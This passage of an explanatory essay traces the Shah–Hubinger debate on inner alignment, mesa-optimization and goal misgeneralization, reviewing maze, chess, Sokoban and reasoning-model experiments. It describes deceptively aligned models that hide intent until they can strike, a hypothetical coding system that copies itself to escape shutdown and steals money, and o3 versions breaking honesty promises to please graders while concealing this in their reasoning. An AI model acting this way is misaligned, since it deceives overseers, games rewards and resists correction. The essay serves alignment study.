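Shah had raised a related doubt in his newsletter in 2020. He expected performance to improve smoothly with more computation, data and model capacity, and he did not expect a clear divide between capability robustness and objective robustness. For instance, an agent that opens two of the three chests in a maze full of keys is hard to classify as either incompetent or pursuing keys.

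A later commenter on *2-D Robustness* thought this line of criticism could go too far, because people can often tell incompetence from bad intent, and researchers can run experiments, such as changing the prompt or training the model a little more. The commenter also thought it was worth continuing to try to tell the two kinds of failure apart, because capability failures may disappear as models grow, while objective failures may get worse. This supports a rough distinction, which Koch and Langosco also kept, but not a precise one.

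Another objection is to Hubinger's definition of outer alignment, which depends on how the base objective would score behavior in every situation, but the objective's scores outside the training data cannot affect the trained model. For example, one reward function for the maze could always reward chests, while another rewards chests when they outnumber keys and keys otherwise. In training, chests always outnumber keys, so both functions give the same scores and produce the same model. Under Hubinger's definition, the first would be outer aligned and the second would not. The functions do differ, but knowing this doesn't help anyone fix the model.

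Restricting outer alignment to the training data would not repair Hubinger's scheme, as a 2020 comment showed. Suppose designers train a robot in a world without lava, using a reward function that happens to give 100 points for touching lava. The function works well in training, but the robot later walks into lava whenever it can, as the function rewards it for doing. If outer alignment requires only that the function work well in training, and inner alignment requires only agreement with the base objective, the robot passes both tests. Shah's second part avoids this problem because it depends on whether people would accept the behavior.

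### Hubinger's case for objectives

Alignment researcher Abram Demski interpreted Hubinger's scheme in *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* (2021) as reflecting Hubinger's belief that the most important catastrophes are intentional, meaning that they come from misaligned objectives rather than blunders. If that belief is right, solving inner alignment removes most of the danger. Otherwise, Shah's approach has an advantage because it also covers models that cause harm by following heuristics.

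Hubinger's other reason is practical. He told Barnett that all the models that most worried him do some search internally, in a meaningful sense, at least to the extent that people do. If so, researchers might be able to separate a model into parts and inspect its objective before the model's behavior in a new situation reveals it. Koch and Langosco accepted that the objective-focused approach is probably useful if models plan toward goals they represent internally. So the choice between the two approaches depends largely on how the models work internally, which is what the original disagreement was about.

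### The exchange with Demski

In a talk, Shah had recommended looking at why a model acts as it does. Demski thought this would take about the same "magic transparency tech" as finding a mesa-objective, and asked how Shah hoped to define "acceptable" behavior without a notion of intent. Shah answered that he didn't hope to, and was happy for "acceptable" to mean "trying to do what we want". He also didn't object to the term "mesa-objective" if it just meant whatever the system is trying to do. He only doubted that this would turn out to be a simple utility function or the output of a particular neuron.

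This answer makes Shah's approach less purely behavioral than it first appears, and developers still have to find out what a model is trying to do. Shah said he was mostly not claiming that his version was easier. He objected to mesa-objectives on the grounds that "these concepts won't apply to the systems we actually build". He did see one practical advantage in his version, which is that developers can ask for acceptable behavior on all reasonably likely inputs, whereas a mesa-objective, as people normally use the term, has to apply to every input.

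In another thread that month, Demski asked how a model could learn what its developers want off-distribution if only training data can influence it. He thought developers might either find data and built-in tendencies that lead to the right generalization or use inner alignment techniques to supply the missing information. Shah preferred the first approach because he didn't expect mesa-objectives to exist in the relevant sense.

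Shah thought the best step by far was to fine-tune the model with rewards or labels that reflect what people actually want. Choosing suitable training environments would also help. Developers could retrain a system periodically, so that it has to work only until the next update and the world has less time to change. In his slides, Shah adds adversarial training, which means looking for inputs that make the model generalize badly and training on them. He also lists interpretability, to check that the network learned the right concepts, and a safe fallback policy for unfamiliar situations.

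None of this proves safety. Shah called a literal guarantee for all situations "pretty doomed", partly because of the no-free-lunch theorem. Under that theorem, no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem, so any guarantee has to assume something about which situations are likely. Demski favored cleaner methods with more theory behind them, but found it very reasonable to aim only for a system that does nothing terrible.

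*Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that dividing tests into in-distribution and out-of-distribution is too coarse, because it also matters how far a new situation is from the training data. For the maze, this suggests training on many ratios of keys to chests, so that an unusual ratio differs only slightly from those in training.

### Deceptive models

A deceptively aligned model, which behaves well only until training can no longer change it, fits easily into Shah's scheme. It passes the first test but fails the second. The relevant change in its situation is that it can now act on its own goal. Hubinger classifies deception as an inner alignment failure if it requires mesa-optimization, and as a failure of objective robustness otherwise.

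Deception is a much bigger problem for Shah's remedies than for his definitions. Good feedback on ordinary behavior can't correct a deceptive model, because that behavior already looks good. Adversarial training works only if testers can produce a situation that the model mistakes for a real opportunity to misbehave. One forum commenter pointed out that a model that plans to behave well until it strikes would look fine to any reward function that judges only outputs, and might take over before retraining could change it. Dealing with deception therefore depends largely on interpretability, even though Shah doubts that there will be a neat objective to find.

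Another reader asked about a model that, while still in training, hacks the computer it runs on and starts doing harm over the internet. The harm would come before deployment, so it is unclear whether Shah's scheme would count it as a failure of outer alignment or of robustness.

### Which generalization a model learns

Shah's approach defines good generalization but does not predict which generalization a given model will learn. The training mazes are consistent with "open chests", "collect keys" and many stranger rules. One reader of Barnett's original proposal predicted that, even with the same reward, the agent's behavior would depend on how much of the maze it could see. An agent that saw the whole maze could easily discover the best policy, going to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest, and would still do well when keys became common. An agent that saw only a five-by-five area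 around itself would be more likely to pick up every key in sight.

Shah told Demski that existing theory did not explain generalization well. A neural network with enough parameters can memorize handwritten digits with random labels, but it then fails on new digits. The same network generalizes well when trained with the correct labels. An explanation therefore has to assume something about the real world or the training data, and Shah thought that theorists were reluctant to make such assumptions.

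Demski suggested infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which an agent relies on partial models, which describe only some features of the world. It assumes that useful partial models of reality exist. Given one, the theory can guarantee that an agent eventually earns at least a certain reward. Shah found the assumption reasonable and agreed that the work might eventually help, but he did not think it had made much progress on the question yet.

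Shah's more recent predictions rely on how developers train models. In a December 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said he found catastrophic misalignment plausible but saw no compelling argument that it would happen by default. Developers were training models by reinforcement learning on tasks that lasted a week at most, so he thought it more natural for them to learn to grab short-term reward than to acquire ambitious long-term goals. He also said that small changes late in training could make one version of a model much more or less prone to misbehave than the last. If the case for a model's safety depends on its good behavior, he wants developers to test that behavior before each release.

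## What experiments show about misgeneralized goals and learned search

Shah claims that capable models can pursue unintended goals even if nobody has found a search inside them. Researchers can test this by watching how models behave in new situations. He also claims that explicit search will not be central to such models. To test that, researchers have to look inside the networks, because behavior alone can't settle it.

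### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported the first experiments designed to show the problem. They used reinforcement learning to train networks to play simple video games from the image on the screen. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In testing, the researchers placed it randomly. The agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

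The reward was correct, but "reach the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same score in training. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go to the coin in testing, and more randomization increased that likelihood further.

Adding a little variety to the training environments doesn't always help much. In a maze game, an agent trained with cheese always in the upper right corner kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents trained with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

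Langosco and colleagues also built Barnett's game of keys and chests. Their training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and their test mazes had the reverse. As Barnett had predicted, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen.

The CoinRun system had two parts: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward and helps to train the actor. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic gave its highest values just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there. The two parts had learned different proxies. This fits Shah's expectation that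 a trained system may have no single obvious objective. However, the training method created the split between actor and critic, and only the actor controls behavior.

These results do not rule out internal search in the agents. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization and that their work does not address whether their agents were mesa-optimizers.

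### The 2022 definition

Shah suggested the name "goal misgeneralization" to Langosco's team, which had been calling the problem "objective robustness failure". *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) then defined the problem for any kind of machine learning.

Their definition starts from a family of functions f_θ, where θ stands for a model's parameters. Training picks a function by its score s(f_θ, D_train) on the training data. Two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, may both score well in training but behave differently on the test data, D_test. Which one training picks then depends on the model's inductive biases and on chance.

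This describes any failure to generalize. To pick out failures that involve goals, Shah and colleagues add two definitions:

- A model is capable of a task in a setting if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well there, for example with a better prompt or a little more training.
- A model's behavior is consistent with a goal in a setting if an observer can view it as doing that task well there without further tuning.

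Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model is capable of what the intended goal requires in the test setting, but its behavior there fits a different goal instead. The definition "does not require that the model has an internal representation of a goal".

The capability condition separates this failure from incompetence more precisely than Langosco's definition did. Shah and colleagues' definition could still include trivial goals, like the bottle cap's goal of behaving like a bottle cap, so they chose examples in which the model does nearly as well as possible on some non-trivial task. What counts as "quickly" or "non-trivial" is a matter of judgment, and they call their account of capabilities provisional.

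### A misleading partner and a needless question

One of their examples uses an agent from earlier research on how agents learn from one another. The agent moves through a 3D world full of obstacles and has to visit colored spheres in an order that changes every episode. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for a wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that knew the correct order, and it learned to follow that partner and remember the order after the partner disappeared.

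In testing, Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and kept losing reward. It could observe its own past rewards, so it had enough information to notice the mistake and start exploring. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, much better than this one did. For comparison, the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map, a failure of capability rather than of its goal.

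The other example involves Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues prompted it with ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknown variables, and the computer asked for both values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when the user asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it responded, "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user replied "6". The instructions in the prompt were to provide the value once all the variables were known, but Gopher behaved as if it had to ask at least one question first.

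The partner example is the stronger of the two. The agent's behavior is complicated and bad for its own reward, but easy to predict if its goal is to follow the partner. Gopher may have just copied a pattern from ten dialogues, and calling that pattern a goal adds little.

A third experiment illustrates Shah's doubt that there is a sharp line between competence and goals. Agents collected apples, which earned reward, and shields, which only protected them from monsters. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always around. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, but it also collected apples. Its behavior fell between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields when there are monsters". An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

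Shah and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as one type of goal misgeneralization and say that the broader problem can occur without explicit search. They acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples provide little evidence about how common the problem is. The examples also don't show that a model without search could cause a catastrophe. The paper's hypothetical catastrophe involves a programming system whose goal is to get people to click "merge" on its code. It predicts that its developers would shut it down for misbehaving, secretly copies itself onto other computers, and steals billions of dollars for bribes. Such a system has to plan in some way, as Hubinger would expect, even if it has no single search procedure with a separate objective.

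Shah later led Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which treats misalignment as an area of risk alongside misuse, mistakes and structural risks. Its first line of defense against misalignment is to try to build an aligned model with methods such as robust training and amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge what a model does. The second is to monitor the model and control its access, to limit the harm if it is misaligned anyway. Robust training is a natural response to failures like those in the 2022 examples. Neither defense depends on finding a mesa-objective, though the approach uses interpretability to strengthen both.

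### Chess without programmed search

Shah and Hubinger first disagreed about search when discussing chess. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can play chess without a programmed tree search. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced about 15 billion training examples. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates. A simple program then played the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

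The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, nearly the same as AlphaZero with its tree search. This supports Shah's prediction that networks would play very well without a programmed search. But his claim was about arbitrary levels of performance, and in a tournament among programs the network was rated well below its teacher, Stockfish (2299 against 2711). The researchers were unsure whether a larger network would close the gap.

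The same tournament included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's method. Each has a policy network, which proposes moves, and a value network, which evaluates positions.

| Engine | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

By the standard rating formula, each engine with search would score 93 to 98 percent of the points against either of its networks playing alone. Hubinger was right that adding search helps a lot, and Shah had not disputed this.

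The experiment does not show whether the network had learned its own search, because Ruoss and colleagues did not examine its internals. They found that for a fixed number of parameters, networks with 8 or 16 layers did much better than networks with 2 or 4. One would expect this if the network used its layers to work through a position in steps, but deeper networks might also just have better heuristics. Search also played a part in training, because Stockfish had searched ahead to produce the estimates.

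### Look-ahead inside Leela

A network can represent future moves, compare different plans, or switch to a new objective, and it can have each of these abilities without the next. Only the third would give Wentworth the retargetable search he hoped for. Studies of Leela provide good evidence that it represents future moves and some evidence that it compares plans.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's policy network without its tree search. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not, since these were likely to require thinking ahead. In each puzzle, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. The researchers trained a probe, a small model that reads the network's activations, to predict where the piece would land on this last move.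 It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a probe trained on a random network.

Probes can find information that a network doesn't use, so Jenner and colleagues also replaced the network's activations on single squares with activations from a slightly altered position. Doing this on the square where the later move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move by a factor of about 6.5, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Even the most important unrelated square had a much smaller effect. So the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play, which they would call search.

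In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the chess network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. Cruz also reported evidence that the network considers more than one sequence of moves.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, traced how a newer Leela network arrives at its two most likely moves. For each move they listed the 100 internal features with the most influence, and on average the two lists shared only about 7 percent of their combined features. The network seems to assess candidate moves in parallel and largely separately. This is a kind of comparison, but it doesn't look much like generating plans and scoring them all by the same standard. In one position, a queen move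 gives immediate checkmate, but the network gave it a probability of only 29 percent and preferred a pawn capture. When the researchers removed one of the player's pawns, which had no apparent bearing on the checkmate, the probability of the queen move rose to 92 percent.

Other learned preferences can also override look-ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela would choose at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. Look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but the last layers favored safer moves, often rejecting a winning sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network away from this preference, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles. In 97 percent of them, the part of Leela that predicts the game's result rated the position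 after the correct move higher than the position after the move Leela chose.

This is close to what Shah told Wentworth to expect, which was that search would play a minor role among many domain-specific tendencies. It is also a problem for any plan to make a model safe by finding its objective, because Leela's choice of move did not follow its own evaluation. But the puzzles are a selected sample, and Jenner's results show that look-ahead matters in many positions that the network gets right.

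### Plans in Sokoban

Stronger evidence of learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent can't pull a box, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no built-in planner or model of the game. Its network is recurrent, so it can process the same position several times before it acts.

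Bush and colleagues used probes to read where the agent expected to move and push boxes. The predictions formed connected routes, which grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the agent started on an obvious route, dropped it when it turned out to be blocked, and formed a longer one. Its plans improved when the researchers made it wait before moving.

In levels with a short route and a long one, the researchers then altered activations in the last layer to change the agent's plans. The agent walked the long way in 98.8 percent of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6 percent. Random changes of similar size worked in only 27.8 and 4.1 percent of attempts, respectively. The agent therefore acts on its plans, and it appears to evaluate and revise them.

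In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism in the same type of network. Groups of activations, one for each direction, mark where a box will move. Learned weights extend a route one square at a time. When a route hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases it. If two routes are possible, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

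Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimizer and that its learned values differ from its reward. The agent lost 0.1 points for each step during training, but the activations that encode a route's value do not encode its length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because it connects to the target first, and the researchers could use this to make the agent take the longer one.

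Their conclusion is reasonable under the definition in "Risks from Learned Optimization". The network generates possible routes and selects among them using something like an internal score, so it is probably the clearest counterexample to the idea that training won't produce search. But the agent's goal is partly in the score and partly in how quickly routes grow, which is more like Shah's mixed design than a search with a separate objective.

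The search is also specific to Sokoban, because its weights encode how boxes move on a grid. Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened those weights, and the agent solved a 40-by-40 level even though it had trained only on 10-by-10 ones. Neither team gave the agent a new objective, such as keeping boxes away from targets. Bush and colleagues say it is an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

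Evidence from inside language models is less complete. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes by representing possible final words for a line of verse before it starts writing the line. This shows that the model represents a future step and more than one candidate for it, but not that it performs a general search. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that Anthropic's explanations apply only to the prompts it studied, whereas their own analysis of weights applies to any input.

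### Do reasoning models undercut Shah's argument?

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o-series, write out long chains of thought before they answer. Critics see this as the kind of search that Shah expected training to avoid because it takes so much computation.

His arithmetic is mostly sound. With 1,000 times the computation, a model that could consider 10^15 plans could consider 10^18, which is still a tiny fraction of 10^100, so the result would still depend heavily on which plans it generated. His argument is weaker when it infers that training will select against search because search takes a lot of computation. Developers have found the extra computation worthwhile on hard problems.

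When a model tries an approach in its written reasoning, finds a mistake and goes back to try another, it is searching in the ordinary sense, unlike when it just carries out a calculation line by line. This search could exist only in the text and not in the weights, with each step coming from heuristics that suggest a sensible next sentence. Shah could then be right about what happens inside the network but wrong about the system as a whole, which matters more for safety because the text affects what the model does.

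A user can also change the objective of a search in text just by asking for something else. That makes the search more like the flexible subroutine Wentworth described than like a mesa-optimizer with one fixed goal. The search doesn't show what makes the model adopt the user's goal.

Good heuristics still matter for this kind of search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (April 2026) reported that its authors knew of no language model that played competition-level chess by reasoning in words. Models have improved since, but Ruoss's much smaller network had already reached grandmaster level in 2024 without writing out any reasoning.

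### What reasoning models learn to aim for

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied what motivates OpenAI's reasoning model o3, using versions from different stages of a training run that did not include safety training. A model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the developers and the grader agree. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained some copies of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and other copies on documents in which these preferences are reversed.

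The models then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A version from late in training broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In other tests, the effect also grew on average, but the trend varied from task to task.

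These results are about the model's motives and do not show how it chooses its actions. A simple learned rule, "do what the grader likes", could produce the same numbers as a search that scores plans by the grader's approval. The results fit Shah's 2025 view that current training tends to teach models to seek short-term reward. But the test cannot show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

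A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal these motives. In tests aimed at reward-seeking, two versions of o3 acted to please graders in 39 to 42 percent of transcripts but mentioned them in only 30 to 32 percent. Reward-seeking may also be harder to correct than the CoinRun agent's habit of running to the right. Moving the coin exposed that habit, so it could be penalized in training, but a model that correctly predicts what its grader rewards will score well however varied the training tasks are.
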